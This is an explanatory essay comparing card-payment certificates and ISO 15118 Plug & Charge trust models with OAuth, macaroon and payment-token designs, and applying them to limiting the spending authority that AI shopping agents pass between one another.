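The shop doesn't have to decide whether to trust the bank in Oslo, because the bank and the Lisbon acquirer both joined the scheme under its rules, and the shop has a contract with the acquirer. The root key lets the terminal check that the scheme has admitted the bank under those agreements. The contracts determine what the bank owes if something goes wrong.

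Visa's *Certificate Authority (CA) contact information* disclaims all warranties about the validity or accuracy of its certificates, except where an agreement with a subscriber or an authorised relying party provides otherwise. Someone without such an agreement who obtained Visa's root key could verify the digital signature on a card, but the result would give them no claim against anyone.

Rafiee and Hupel reach a similar view of central bank digital currency, electronic money that a central bank would issue to the public. They want it to have its own certificate system with the central bank at the root, because the web's existing system wasn't built for the purpose and the bank needs control over the rules. They also point out that card schemes have a simpler problem, because cards don't pay each other and the certificates only have to work in one direction, from the customer's card to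 the shop's terminal. Digital cash would have to pass between two people's cards while both are offline, which makes certificates much harder to renew. If agents start buying from other agents, each will need to check the other, and their certificate system will look more like the one proposed for digital currency.

### What the ticket merchant could borrow

With one trusted root key on its server, the ticket merchant could check an agent without contacting anyone, even if it had never heard of the agent's operator. That check would be enough for low-risk decisions, such as whether to let the agent look at the seating plan.

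Before taking the order, though, the merchant would have to check with whoever holds the account and tracks the limit, as a terminal checks with the issuer. A certificate issued last week can't show whether the user has since called off the errand, or whether the agent spent the €300 at another shop ten minutes ago. An online shop nearly always has a connection, so I see little reason for it to accept such an order offline.

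But the issuer can only check a payment against what it has been told. If the agent pays with an ordinary card, the issuer knows the balance and the card's spending limit but not the €300 limit, and may well approve an order for €400. Someone has to register the lower limit with the issuer first, for example through a payment token, a substitute card number that can have its own limits. Asking the issuer every time also has two drawbacks that card customers have long accepted: one company sees all the agent's purchases, and the merchant can't sell when that company's systems are down.

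EMVCo listed agentic payments among its meeting topics in its 2026 newsletter and has published a draft format for digital credentials that authenticate card payments.

### A key in a chip and a key in a file

Dynamic and combined authentication stop copying only because the private key is very hard to read out of the chip. According to EMVCo's *EMV Security*, 14 independent laboratories test products against known attacks, and EMVCo has evaluated more than 900 card products. Where applicable, the tests require a "High" level of resistance.

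An agent's private key usually sits in a file or in the memory of an ordinary server. An intruder who copies the key can run a second agent elsewhere that signs every fresh random number correctly, so dynamic authentication is no better than static authentication against this kind of theft.

An operator can better protect its keys by keeping them in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without releasing the key. Banks already use these modules for their master keys. An intruder who takes over the server can't copy the key, but he can have the module sign his orders for as long as he controls the server. A stolen card can be misused in a similar way, but the thief has to tap it in a shop for each purchase, while a hijacked server can send thousands of orders in a minute.

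The transaction counter used in cards would be easier to adopt. If an agent numbered its signed orders, a thief with a copied key would sooner or later repeat a number the agent had already used or skip ahead in the sequence, and the account holder could then block the key. This works only if each running copy of the agent has its own key and counter, because legitimate copies sharing a key would also produce repeated or skipped numbers. The discrepancy may also appear too late to stop the thief's first order.

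## How cars and chargers trust each other across operators

Each card scheme runs the root authority for all its cards, but in electric-vehicle charging several firms run competing root authorities. A car may therefore arrive at a charger whose certificates lead to a root key the car doesn't hold. A merchant dealing with unfamiliar agents is likely to have the same problem.

Suppose a driver from Utrecht plugs in at a charger in Lyon. Four kinds of company have a part in the sale:

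- The carmaker built the car and installed its first key.
- The charge-point operator runs the charger in Lyon.
- The mobility provider holds the driver's charging contract and pays for the electricity she uses.
- A clearing house passes authorizations and bills between operators and providers, though some of them connect directly.

Drivers have mostly identified themselves with a plastic charging card or a phone app. Plug & Charge, defined in the standard ISO 15118, replaces these with certificates. *Public Key Infrastructure for ISO 15118* (Driessen and Klapwijk, 2022) describes how the certificates relate to each other. The study comes from ElaadNL, a research centre of the Dutch grid operators.

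| Certificate | Who issues it | Who checks it | Root at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory certificate | The carmaker | The mobility provider, before it prepares a contract | The carmaker's own root or a charging root |
| Contract certificate | The mobility provider | The charger | The provider's own root or a charging root |
| Charger certificate | An authority under a charging root | The car | A charging root |
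| Provisioning certificate | An authority under a charging root | The car, when it receives a contract | A charging root |

"Charging root" here means the standard's V2G (vehicle-to-grid) root. A chain can have up to two intermediate authorities between the root and the certificate at the bottom.

### From the factory to the bill

Primbs, Kern and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Plug-and-Charge Authorization for Electric Vehicles with OAuth2 and OIDC*, follow a contract through its whole life. CharIN's *Interoperability Guide* (2023), from an industry association for charging, fills in steps that the standard leaves open. For the driver from Utrecht, they would go like this:

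1. The carmaker stores a key pair and a factory certificate in the car. The certificate contains an identification number for that car.
2. The driver signs up with a mobility provider and gives it the number. The standard doesn't specify how she finds it. CharIN recommends a code on the car's screen or in an app, or an automatic transfer from the carmaker.
3. The provider uses the number to fetch the factory certificate. It then generates a new key pair, issues a contract certificate with the driver's account number, and encrypts the new private key so that only this car can decrypt it.
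4. A provisioning service signs the package. The car may not hold the provider's root key, but it can check this signature against a charging root.
5. The car receives the package through a charger or the carmaker's mobile connection. It checks the signature, decrypts the private key and stores it.
6. In Lyon, the charger sends its certificates. The car checks them against a charging root, and the two set up an encrypted connection.
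7. The car sends its contract certificate. The charger replies with a fresh random number, the car signs it with the contract key, and the charger checks the signature and the provider's certificate chain.
8. During the session, the car may also sign the meter readings as evidence for the bill.
9. The operator bills the provider, and the provider bills the driver.

Step 7 works much like dynamic authentication on a payment card, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the car will charge. The operator also needs an agreement with the provider, either directly or through a clearing house, or it has no way to get paid. At CharIN's *Workshop on PKI Governance and Solutions, Part B* (2023), a standards engineer from the charging company ChargePoint pointed out that Plug & Charge fails without such an agreement.

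Primbs and colleagues warn that because the provider generates the contract keys in step 3, a leak at one provider could expose the billing credentials of many drivers. Like a card's cryptogram, the signed meter readings are also weaker evidence in a dispute because the provider has had the key too.

The same step gives the carmaker some power over the driver's choice of provider, which it didn't have with plastic charging cards. A provider can't prepare a contract without the factory certificate, and carmakers are setting up their own mobility services. Driessen and Klapwijk think this puts independent providers at a disadvantage that only market rules can correct.

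### Authentication on both sides

The steps above follow the 2014 edition of ISO 15118-2. When the car and the charger set up their connection, only the charger has to authenticate itself. The car does so later, inside the encrypted connection, by signing with its contract key.

ISO 15118-20, from 2022, adds a vehicle certificate, which the carmaker installs. Kailus, Kern and Krauß (2024), in *Self-Sovereign Identity for Electric Vehicle Charging*, explain that the car now presents this certificate while the connection is being set up, and still signs with its contract key afterwards. The charger can thus recognise a genuine car before it learns anything about a contract. The new edition also requires encryption for every message, while the older one allowed some functions to run without it. (How many public chargers follow either edition correctly is a separate matter.)

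The extra check means chargers also need the carmakers' root keys. Unlike card certificates, charging certificates have to work in both directions, so a missing root on either side can stop the connection. CharIN expects the two editions to coexist, so many companies will have to support both.

### Joining several roots

ISO 15118 defines what a charging root does but doesn't name a company to run it. In 2022, Driessen and Klapwijk counted four charging roots that were operating or preparing to operate in Europe. Suppose the Utrecht car holds only root A's key, while the charger in Lyon has a certificate under root B. Even if both certificates are valid, the car can't check the charger's.

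The simplest solution is a single root for everybody. Each car and charger needs only one root key, except while a new key is replacing an old one. But the company or agency that runs the root can set prices and shut out competitors, and a failure at the root affects the whole market. Driessen and Klapwijk also doubt that all companies and governments would agree on one.

With mutual recognition, several roots exist and every carmaker installs all of them. Hubject, which runs the first charging root in commercial use, proposed this at the CharIN workshop. It noted that each root takes only about 800 bytes and that charge-point operators would not have to change anything. The scheme depends on carmakers, which can leave out a root for commercial reasons or because their cars have no free slot for it. Carmakers gave Driessen and Klapwijk inconsistent answers about how many slots their cars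 have. Six roots need less than 5 kilobytes, so the limit probably comes more from how carmakers designed the storage than from the cost of memory. Operators could instead join every root themselves, but then they would pay several sets of fees and pass the cost on to drivers.

With cross-certification, the charger sends an extra certificate so that the car doesn't need root B installed. Root A signs this cross-certificate, which contains B's name and public key, and the charger in Lyon sends it along with its own chain. The car checks the cross-certificate with A's key, then uses B's key to check the rest of the chain. For cars that hold only B to use chargers under A, B must also sign a certificate containing A's key.

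A now vouches for every authority under B, including ones it has never examined. If one of them issues a certificate to a fraudulent charger, A's cars will accept that charger too.

The number of certificates also grows quickly. With six roots, each has to sign the keys of the other five, which makes 30 cross-certificates, and a seventh root adds another twelve. For *n* roots, the total is *n*(*n* − 1). A bridge authority reduces this to 2*n*, because each root exchanges certificates only with the bridge.

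| Roots | Cross-certificates between all pairs | Cross-certificates with a bridge | Entries on a trust list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 10 |

A bridge adds two certificates to each chain, though, and ISO 15118-2 has no room for them. It also brings back a central party that everyone has to trust.

A trust list needs just one entry per root. A list manager examines the roots and signs a list of those it accepts. Cars or carmakers check the manager's signature and install everything on the list. The price is that the whole market depends on the list manager. If it admits a bad root, every car that follows the list will trust that root, and if it removes a good one by mistake, chargers across Europe may stop working for Plug & Charge. (Who should hold this position is a question of governance.)

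A list doesn't save space in the car, which still has to store all six roots. To download the list from a charger, the car first needs a secure connection, which it can't set up if the charger's root is one of the new entries. New roots would therefore have to go out well before any charger used them, perhaps three months ahead. Driessen and Klapwijk think it more realistic for the carmaker to check the list and send the roots to its cars over the mobile network. That works, but the carmaker could skip an entry unless market rules forbid it.

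Their project tested both cross-certification and a trust list with companies from several countries. They conclude that cross-certification suits a market with about three roots and cars with little storage, and that a trust list is better when there are more roots, if cars can store them all. The two methods can also run side by side. A trust list seems the better long-term choice, because thirty cross-certificates have to be renewed, distributed and sometimes withdrawn, and errors can occur each time.

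### Valid certificates, but no valid path

The field tests also showed that a connection can fail even when every certificate is in date, correctly signed and issued by an honest authority. The car must also be able to trace the charger's certificate back to a root certificate it holds, and this can fail for several reasons.

One problem is that the charger may send the wrong chain. A charger with cross-certificates has several chains it could send, so the car should list the root certificates it trusts when it opens the connection. ISO 15118-2 requires this, but some common encryption libraries didn't support it. Without the list, the charger in Lyon might send a chain that ends at B, and the car would reject it even though the charger had stored a suitable cross-certificate.

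A cross-certificate can also make the chain too long. ISO 15118-2 allows at most two intermediate authorities, and a cross-certificate between roots counts as one of them. If B's operators already use two, cars that hold only A can't accept their chargers, though cars that hold only B may still be able to use A's chargers if A's chains are shorter. Driessen and Klapwijk suggest having A sign the key of an intermediate authority under B, which keeps the chain short, and limiting B to one such authority, which keeps the number of cross-certificates manageable.

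Software links two certificates by matching the issuer's name on one to the holder's name on the next. Some programs failed to make this match when the parts of the name, such as country and organisation, were in a different order, even though the company and its key were the same.

Installing a contract can fail in a similar way. The provisioning service's signature must trace back to a root certificate stored in the car, but the service may not know which roots the car has. The service also has to answer the car within about five seconds, so services often sign packages in advance. CharIN suggests preparing several versions of a package under different roots, in the hope that the car has one of them.

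A car with two contracts also needs to know which mobility providers the charger's operator works with, but the list of roots it sends when it connects only helps the charger choose its own certificates. Under ISO 15118-2, a car that picks the wrong contract has to end the session and start again, including the encrypted connection. The ChargePoint engineer proposed that the car first send a short code for each of its providers, such as "NLCPI", and that the charger return the ones it accepts. This would prevent the wasted attempt, but the car would send the codes before encryption starts.

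### Replacing parts of the system with OAuth

Primbs and colleagues want to simplify how a contract gets into the car. In their design, the driver pairs her phone with the car by scanning a code on its screen. She picks a provider in the app and sets limits, such as the dates of a car rental or a maximum cost per day. The car sends these limits to the provider's authorization server. The driver signs in on her phone, checks that the phone and the car show the same short code, reviews the limits and approves.

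The car then receives an access token and generates its own key pair in a security chip. It sends the public key and the token to the provider, which returns a contract certificate. The private key never leaves the car, so a leak at the provider can't expose it. The design also requires no changes to chargers, and it removes two of the four certificate chains by making the factory certificate and the provisioning service's signature unnecessary.

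Primbs and colleagues tested the design by running the setup by hand 50 times, with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, in place of the car. Each run transferred about 8.7 kilobytes over the internet. The processing steps took roughly 1.5 seconds in total, excluding a five-second wait and the time the user needed. They also analysed the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. It found no attacks on the installation, assuming that the pairing code and the driver's use of her phone are secure and that nobody has stolen the long-term keys of the companies and devices involved.

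The evaluation covers the limits in less detail, though they are the most interesting part for agents. Any charger can enforce the rental dates, because they become the start and end dates of the contract certificate. A cost limit would go into an additional field, which existing chargers are not required to read. Even a charger that did read it would have no record of how much had been spent charging the car elsewhere that day. The provider would have to track the total, much as a card issuer does.

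The design also leaves the charger's own certificate chain unchanged, so the car in Lyon would still need a path to root B, even with a better contract.

### Self-sovereign identity

Kailus and colleagues are more concerned about privacy. A contract certificate shows the driver's account number to every charger, and regular charging sessions at a hospital could reveal something about her health. They propose using self-sovereign identity, in which people or devices keep signed credentials in their own digital wallet and disclose only what the other side needs.

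The car's wallet holds a contract credential from the mobility provider. At the charger, the car produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. The charger checks the proof using the provider's public key and data about withdrawn credentials, both of which are on a shared ledger. The car also encrypts a message containing its contract number for the provider, and the charger forwards it without being able to read it. The operator can then bill the provider without learning who the driver is, and the provider can bill the driver without learning where she charged.

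The prototype compares with the ordinary method as follows:

| | Ordinary certificates | Self-sovereign identity |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a contract | 4,449 bytes, 0.33 seconds | 14,962 bytes, 2.79 seconds |
| Authorizing a charge | 1,517 bytes, 0.86 seconds | 7,660 bytes, 0.49 seconds |

Installation is much slower, but it happens rarely. Authorization is faster, mainly because the charger no longer has to check the contract's certificate chain. These times were measured on a laptop, so a car's controller might take longer. Kailus and colleagues also used Tamarin to analyse security and privacy, in a model that assumes the ledger is secure.

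The proposal may not get rid of central authorities. A "steward" decides which mobility providers may write to the ledger, which is close to what a trust-list manager does. In the prototype, the charger identifies itself with ordinary certificates, so the car still needs the right charging root certificate. The proposal seems to improve privacy, but it leaves the problem of multiple roots largely unsolved.

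### Paying with a card through the cable

The card industry has sought a role in Plug & Charge. The Secure Technology Alliance, a payments industry group, earlier proposed that cars deliver a payment credential when they plug in, but chargers would have needed changes to accept it. In March 2026, EMVCo (2026) published version 1.0 of a use-case document that relies more on what chargers already do.

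Chakrabarty describes how a driver can pay for charging by plugging in the car in *Increasing EV Charging Convenience and Reducing Friction*. The driver first links a payment card to the car through an app or the car's console. This creates an ISO 15118 contract certificate tied to the card, which the car stores. When she plugs in, the charger validates the contract and the session is billed to her card. Secure Remote Commerce, EMVCo's specification for online card checkout, connects the charging and card payment systems. EMVCo added data fields for charging in version 1.5.

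EMVCo, which promotes the method, expects that carmakers won't need new hardware and that charge-point operators will need only limited changes to their central systems. But a joint project that CharIN (2025) announced with EMVCo is still working out how the two systems fit together. If the method works, it could help where operators and mobility providers have no agreement, because the card schemes already connect many banks and merchants, but it doesn't settle which roots a car should hold.

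EMVCo may use the same technology for AI agents. Manahan (2026) reports that an EMVCo task force on payments by agents is examining Secure Remote Commerce and other options.

### The same arrangement for agents

In the ticket example, the user's bank corresponds to the mobility provider, the agent operator to the carmaker, and the merchant to the charger and its operator. A card scheme could act as the clearing house. The agent operator would give each copy of the agent a key and a first certificate. The user would approve one copy in her banking app, and the bank would issue a contract certificate for that copy's key. At the ticket shop, the agent would present the contract certificate and sign a random number. The merchant would check the certificate chain up to the bank's root and collect payment through the card scheme.

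The merchant could then sell to an agent whose operator it had never heard of, as a charger under ISO 15118-2 can accept a contract without checking who built the car. A merchant that also wanted to know the operator could ask for the first certificate too, as chargers do under the newer edition. The design by Primbs and colleagues would suit this better than the original procedure, because the agent would generate its own key and the bank would never have a copy.

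Some of the difficulties in charging would matter less for AI agents. A merchant's server can store thousands of root certificates and install a new one within minutes, while a car has limited slots for them and may stay on the road for fifteen years. This difference removes the main practical objection to a trust list and leaves little reason to build a web of cross-certificates between agent authorities. The merchant would still have to trust the list manager, and mismatched names or missing hints could break a certificate path on a server as easily as in a car.

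A contract certificate under ISO 15118 allows the car to charge and normally contains no spending limit. This is tolerable because the battery's capacity limits the cost of each charge. At €0.70 per kilowatt-hour, filling an empty 60 kWh battery costs €42. An agent has no comparable physical limit, so with an equally general certificate it could spend whatever the bank allowed, at any shop that accepted the certificate. To enforce a user's €300 limit, the bank would have to know the limit and track spending against it, as with a card payment.

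A driver who plugs in the cable also knows which charger she is paying, while the user of a shopping agent may not know which merchant the agent chose until the order has gone through. A charger sells a single product, and a meter records the amount, which the car can sign for. The ticket merchant would need something closer to a card's combined authentication, with a signature on the order itself.

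Agents also differ from cars in how easily they can be copied. A carmaker installs a factory key in one car, and the contract stays there until it expires or the driver changes provider. An agent operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in a minute and delete them an hour later. The times that Primbs and colleagues measured suggest that a computer could issue that many certificates, but no user will compare codes on two screens for every copy. The user would have to approve the operator's product once and let the operator decide which copies may use the contract, so the bank would depend on the operator's controls far more than a mobility provider depends on a carmaker's.

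## Limiting what an agent may do

A contract certificate modelled on the one in an electric car would let an agent pay for concert tickets, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying €400 when the limit is €300. Someone has to write the limit in a form that a merchant or bank can check automatically. The limit must also hold after the agent hands part of the job to another agent, which may belong to a different company.

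### Scope and attenuation

A scope is the set of requests its holder may make. Each request is fully specified, such as "buy two seats for this concert from this merchant today for €280". The booking agent's scope contains that request, but not the same purchase at €400 or two seats for another concert.

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as one party passes it to the next. Let S₀ be the user's own authority, S₁ the scope that the user gives the booking agent, and S₂ the scope that the booking agent gives a sub-agent. For every step *i* in the chain, the rule is

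Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ

Each delegate's permissions must be a subset of its delegator's. A booking agent that is allowed to buy up to two seats for up to €300 can pass on "up to two seats for up to €200", but not "up to three seats for up to €200", because it isn't allowed to buy three seats itself.

Otsuka and colleagues call this the defining constraint of delegated identity. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, says that scope must not expand at any step and should preferably narrow. It also advises organisations to cap the number of steps in chains they control.

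The rule works only if the scope describes whole requests. Suppose a user allows €300 for the ticket shop and €20 for a parking app. If the token lists the amounts and merchants separately, a €300 payment to the parking app passes, because both the amount and the merchant are on the lists. To avoid this, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats each permission as a complete combination of details, including operation, destination, purpose and amount.

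### What OAuth can express

In basic OAuth, a scope is a list of short text labels such as "tickets:buy". The subset check is easy because the server only has to compare two lists. OAuth already applies this rule when an app renews an expired token. The app may request fewer labels than the user approved but can't add any. However, a label can't express an amount such as €300 unless the merchant defines a separate label for every amount.

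Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, replaces the labels with structured objects. Each object has a type, such as a payment, and fields for that type, such as a payee and an amount. The authorization server can show these details to the user and write the approved version into the token. The server must reject any type it doesn't support.

The subset check becomes harder, though. Lowering the maximum price narrows a permission, but so does raising the minimum seat quality. Software can't tell from the numbers alone which direction is narrower, so whoever defines a type also has to define how to compare two objects of that type.

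Token exchange, an extension from 2020, lets one agent delegate to another. The booking agent sends the authorization server its own token and a credential for the sub-agent, and the server returns a new token for the sub-agent. The new token can name the user in one field and the sub-agent in another, called "act" for actor. If the sub-agent passes the job on, the server puts the new agent in the "act" field and nests the earlier one inside it, so the merchant can read the whole chain.

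The standard also permits tokens that name only the user, so the agent appears to be the user. The Coalition for Secure AI advises against this for anything beyond simple tool use. Even with a full chain, the merchant must base its decision on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. The chain also doesn't prove that the scope narrowed at each step, because the standard leaves the new token's scope to the server's policy. The merchant has to trust that the server compared the new scope with the old one.

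Transaction tokens, still an IETF draft, are used inside the merchant's own systems, where an order may pass through separate services for seats, prices and payment. The first service exchanges the agent's access token for a signed token that describes this one order and lasts a few minutes at most. The other services pass the signed token along unchanged, so the last one receives the same order for two seats at €280. These later services never receive the access token, so an intruder in one of them can't use it to place other orders.

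Transaction tokens only work within one trust domain, such as a single company. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing token mechanisms in general were designed for one domain and a few steps, and don't adequately limit authority that agents repeatedly pass on between companies.

### A token for two tickets

Suppose the booking agent has found two seats for €280, fees included, and starts a sub-agent to place the order. It exchanges its €300 token for a narrower one, which might contain these fields:

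| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The ticket shop's authorization server | Identifies who signed the token |
| sub | Customer 7193 | Identifies whose authority the agent is using |
| act | The buying sub-agent | Identifies who is acting now |
| act, nested inside | The booking agent | Records who passed on the job |
| aud | The ticket shop's order service | Other services must reject the token |
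| exp | 14:15 today | The token expires 15 minutes after the server issues it |
| jti | A unique number | Lets the shop recognise a token it has seen before |
| cnf | A hash of the sub-agent's public key | A thief also needs the private key |
| type | Ticket purchase | Determines which of the fields below may follow |
| event, seats | This concert, row F, seats 11 and 12 | Excludes other seats and other concerts |
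| maximum total | €280, fees included | Settles whether the booking fee counts |
| uses | 1 | Rules out a second order |
| further delegation | No | The sub-agent can't pass on the job |

The short names in the upper part come from existing standards. The "ticket purchase" type and its fields are invented for this example, because no shared standard defines them.

The list of limits could be longer. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's grant that includes a limit on each payment, a limit on the total of all payments, and an amount above which a human must approve. The paper comes from ChainIT, a company that sells authority checks for payments.

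The "cnf" field ties the token to a key, as in DPoP. Flanagan reports that on 14 September the OAuth group discussed a proposal to prove possession of that key with HTTP Message Signatures instead, which could also cover the order.

A token this narrow is possible only because the booking agent has already chosen the seats. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. The first grant therefore has to let the agent search while limiting what it can do afterwards. For a ticket purchase, the user could first give the agent broad permission to look at seats and prices, and the server could issue a narrow purchase token once the agent has chosen.

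### Tokens the holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every step. With some capability tokens, the holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone. The best-known design is the macaroon, which Google researchers published in 2014. It relies on a keyed hash, a fingerprint of a message that only someone with the right key can compute. Written H(key, message), it works like this:

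1. The server picks a secret key K and computes s₀ = H(K, token number).
2. It adds the restriction "this ticket shop only" by computing s₁ = H(s₀, restriction). The booking agent receives the token number, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The booking agent adds "at most €280" by computing s₂ = H(s₁, new restriction). It gives the sub-agent the number, both restrictions and s₂.
4. When the sub-agent places an order, a checker who knows K recomputes the whole chain. If the result equals s₂, the checker tests the order against both restrictions.

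The sub-agent can add a third restriction in the same way. To remove the €280 limit it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. If Rⱼ is the set of requests that restriction *j* allows, the token's scope after *n* restrictions is

S = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Each new restriction can only remove requests from this set, so the subset rule always holds and no server has to compare two scopes.

The method has some practical weaknesses. The checker must refuse any order with a restriction it doesn't understand, because ignoring a restriction would widen the scope. The sub-agent must never see s₁, for example in a shared log, or it could discard the €280 limit. Since checking requires the secret key, an outside merchant would still have to ask the server to check the token. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so anyone with the server's public key can check a token.

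Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle to limiting what an agent may do. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) cites work by Prakash on capability tokens that bind delegated authority to specific calls. Reference implementations of that design checked a token in under a millisecond.

### Payment tokens

Card networks limit authority differently, by replacing the card number with a substitute in the same format. This is called payment tokenisation, and it happens when someone adds a card to a phone. The network records which card the substitute stands for and where it may be used, for instance only from that phone or only at one merchant.

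When the customer pays, the merchant receives the substitute number, often with a one-time cryptogram, and sends it through the acquirer to the network. The network checks whether the payment meets the recorded restrictions, looks up the real card number and passes the payment to the issuer. If a thief steals a substitute number from one shop's database and tries it at another shop, the network refuses the payment.

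The network enforces these restrictions, so the merchant doesn't need to understand them. This is a big advantage over Rich Authorization Requests, where the merchant's software must be able to read every field.

Mastercard extended the method to agents when it announced Agent Pay in April 2025. Agents must register with Mastercard before they can pay. An agent token is a substitute number linked to one registered agent and to the permission its user has given, so a number copied from one agent shouldn't work for another. The issuer can also see that an agent made the payment and treat it differently from one the customer made by hand.

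Payment tokens work well for limiting the amount, merchant and time of a purchase. They work less well for limiting what is bought, because an ordinary card payment message contains an amount and a merchant but not a concert date or a seat number. A network could block a €400 order, but it would probably let through a €280 order for the wrong evening. To catch that mistake, the merchant needs a token like the one above or a signed record of what the user asked for.

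### How €300 becomes €900

Suppose the booking agent starts three sub-agents to save time, each trying a different shop, and gives each one a token with a €300 limit. Every token passes the subset check, because €300 is no more than the booking agent's own limit. Each sub-agent buys a pair of tickets for €300, so the user ends up with six tickets and a bill for €900.

Every party followed the rule. The trouble is that the rule compares each sub-agent with its parent, but never compares the sub-agents with each other. It also looks at one request at a time, while a budget limits a sum. If *B* is the budget and *xⱼ* is what sub-agent *j* spends, the condition the user cares about is

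x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B

Zhu and Wang give the same example with a limit of 100 units and two successors, which can spend 200 between them. Capability tokens are just as vulnerable, because an agent can make restricted copies offline and nobody counts them. Even a single €300 token can be overspent if it works at three shops that don't share records.

One remedy is to split the budget, giving each sub-agent €100. No one has to coordinate the purchases afterwards, but one sub-agent may have too little money while others have some left. If the cheapest pair costs €280, no sub-agent can buy it, even though the user's total budget would cover it. Splitting also works only if no sub-agent can spend its €100 twice, so each token still has to be limited to one shop or one use.

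A shared counter avoids stranded money. One service keeps the total, and each sub-agent must get its approval before buying. The service must check the balance and deduct the purchase in a single step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it may read a balance of €300 for both before deducting either, and approve both even if they add up to more than €300. Blackburn and colleagues list this as a way to defeat ordinary payment limits.

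The third option is to reserve the money before spending it, as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. A sub-agent reserves €280, which leaves €20 for the others. If the shop charges only €270, the service records that and releases €10. If the seats are sold out, it releases the whole €280. In the ChainIT design, the sub-agent's payment receives a single-use credential for that exact transaction only after the reservation.

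| Remedy | Result for the tickets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split the budget | At most €300 in total, but no sub-agent can afford a €280 pair | Money sits unused with the wrong sub-agent |
| Shared counter | The first purchase goes through and the counter blocks the rest | Every purchase depends on one service, which sees them all |
| Reservation | The first sub-agent to reserve can finish its order | As for the counter, plus money tied up in holds |

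Reservations are hard to manage when a sub-agent loses its connection after sending an order, because the service can't tell whether the shop charged the card. Releasing the reservation too early could let other sub-agents overspend, but keeping it could block the whole errand over a purchase that never happened.

The sub-agents share a limit on the number of tickets as well as a budget. If two of them each find a pair of tickets for €140, they can buy both pairs and stay under €300, but the user will have four. The number of tickets therefore needs a counter too.

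For an errand like this, it seems simplest to let the sub-agents search but not buy. The booking agent compares their results and places the one order itself. Zhu and Wang's protocol has a similar option that lets at most one successor hold a given permission. Reservations make more sense when agents have to buy in parallel, for example when a company's purchasing agents share a monthly budget. For card payments, the issuer or the network could keep the total.

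### Research on longer chains

Much of the recent research starts from *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by South and colleagues. They propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the sign-in protocol built on OAuth, with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, records that the user authorized the agent and within what limits. They also want to translate plain-language instructions into permissions that software can enforce and people can inspect.

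That covers the first step well, but longer chains of delegation raise other problems. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) is a conceptual proposal for a signed "Delegation Grant" at each step. The merchant would accept a request only if the credentials and the proof of key possession are valid, an unbroken chain of grants leads back to a party the merchant trusts, each grant is no wider than the one before, and nobody has withdrawn any of the grants.

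The two surveys of 2026 differ in emphasis. Otsuka and colleagues look mainly at standards and products, and identify the lack of a deployed standard for checking a chain of several steps as the central gap in accountability. Zhou and Zhang cover research prototypes and find several that handle parts of the problem:

- CAPMAS uses macaroons to narrow permissions and chooses the initial scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions.
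- SUDP keeps the user's credentials with a custodian, which carries out only the operation the user approved.
- Bounded Agents keeps a history of the session and its budget, and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time.

Zhou and Zhang note that choosing the scope of an agent's permissions may depend on an AI model. The cryptography in CAPMAS can guarantee that a sub-agent never gets more permissions than its parent, but if the model gave the parent too many, every token in the chain may be valid but too broad.

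Zhu and Wang tested their protocol more thoroughly than most. It's for agents that change their own code, split into several versions or return to an earlier one. A ledger outside the agents' control records each version's share of the budget. When one version replaces another, the ledger blocks the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so the two can never spend at the same time. An agent that returns to an earlier version of its code doesn't get back the money that version has already spent.

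Two separate implementations each ran the same 32 test decisions. Together they allowed 28 requests and refused 36, and all 64 results matched what the protocol requires. An independent checker accepted all 64 records and rejected all 28 deliberately falsified versions. The protocol also passed 16 tests with a crash at a critical moment and 32 with competing requests in different orders.

These results support the bookkeeping more than the protocol as a whole. The prototype doesn't authenticate callers or use public-key signatures, and the proofs assume that every payment passes through the ledger's checkpoint. An agent could spend freely with a card number that bypasses this checkpoint.

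Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández formalize a related point, that delegation doesn't imply authorization. An agent may have a user's permission and still make a request that breaks the rules that apply at that moment. Their prototype uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a request satisfies a policy without revealing the agent's private details. It handles one agent and one checker, and they list the lack of support for chains of several agents among its limitations.

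### Tracing who delegated what

If a purchase goes wrong after passing through several agents, the user needs linked records to tell which agent made the mistake and whom to ask for a refund. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled.

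In this design, the user's software records the instructions and approvals, each agent records its actions and the jobs it passed on, and the airline records what it sold. All the records carry a shared trace identifier, so an auditor can later put them in order. An agent's own log is weak evidence against its operator, so the records can go to a separate store or a public log that makes later changes visible. The design builds on token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests and transaction tokens. It is meant for investigations after the event, so it wouldn't stop the business-class booking.

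The IETF has been slow to take up the work. Kühlewind (2026) argued in a May proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, that existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of what agents do but offer no common way to connect the parts. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session on 6 July. It then gave AUDIT a session at the November meeting in San Francisco to explore whether and how to set up a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of specific solutions and set aside 30 minutes for open discussion of the group's scope and charter.

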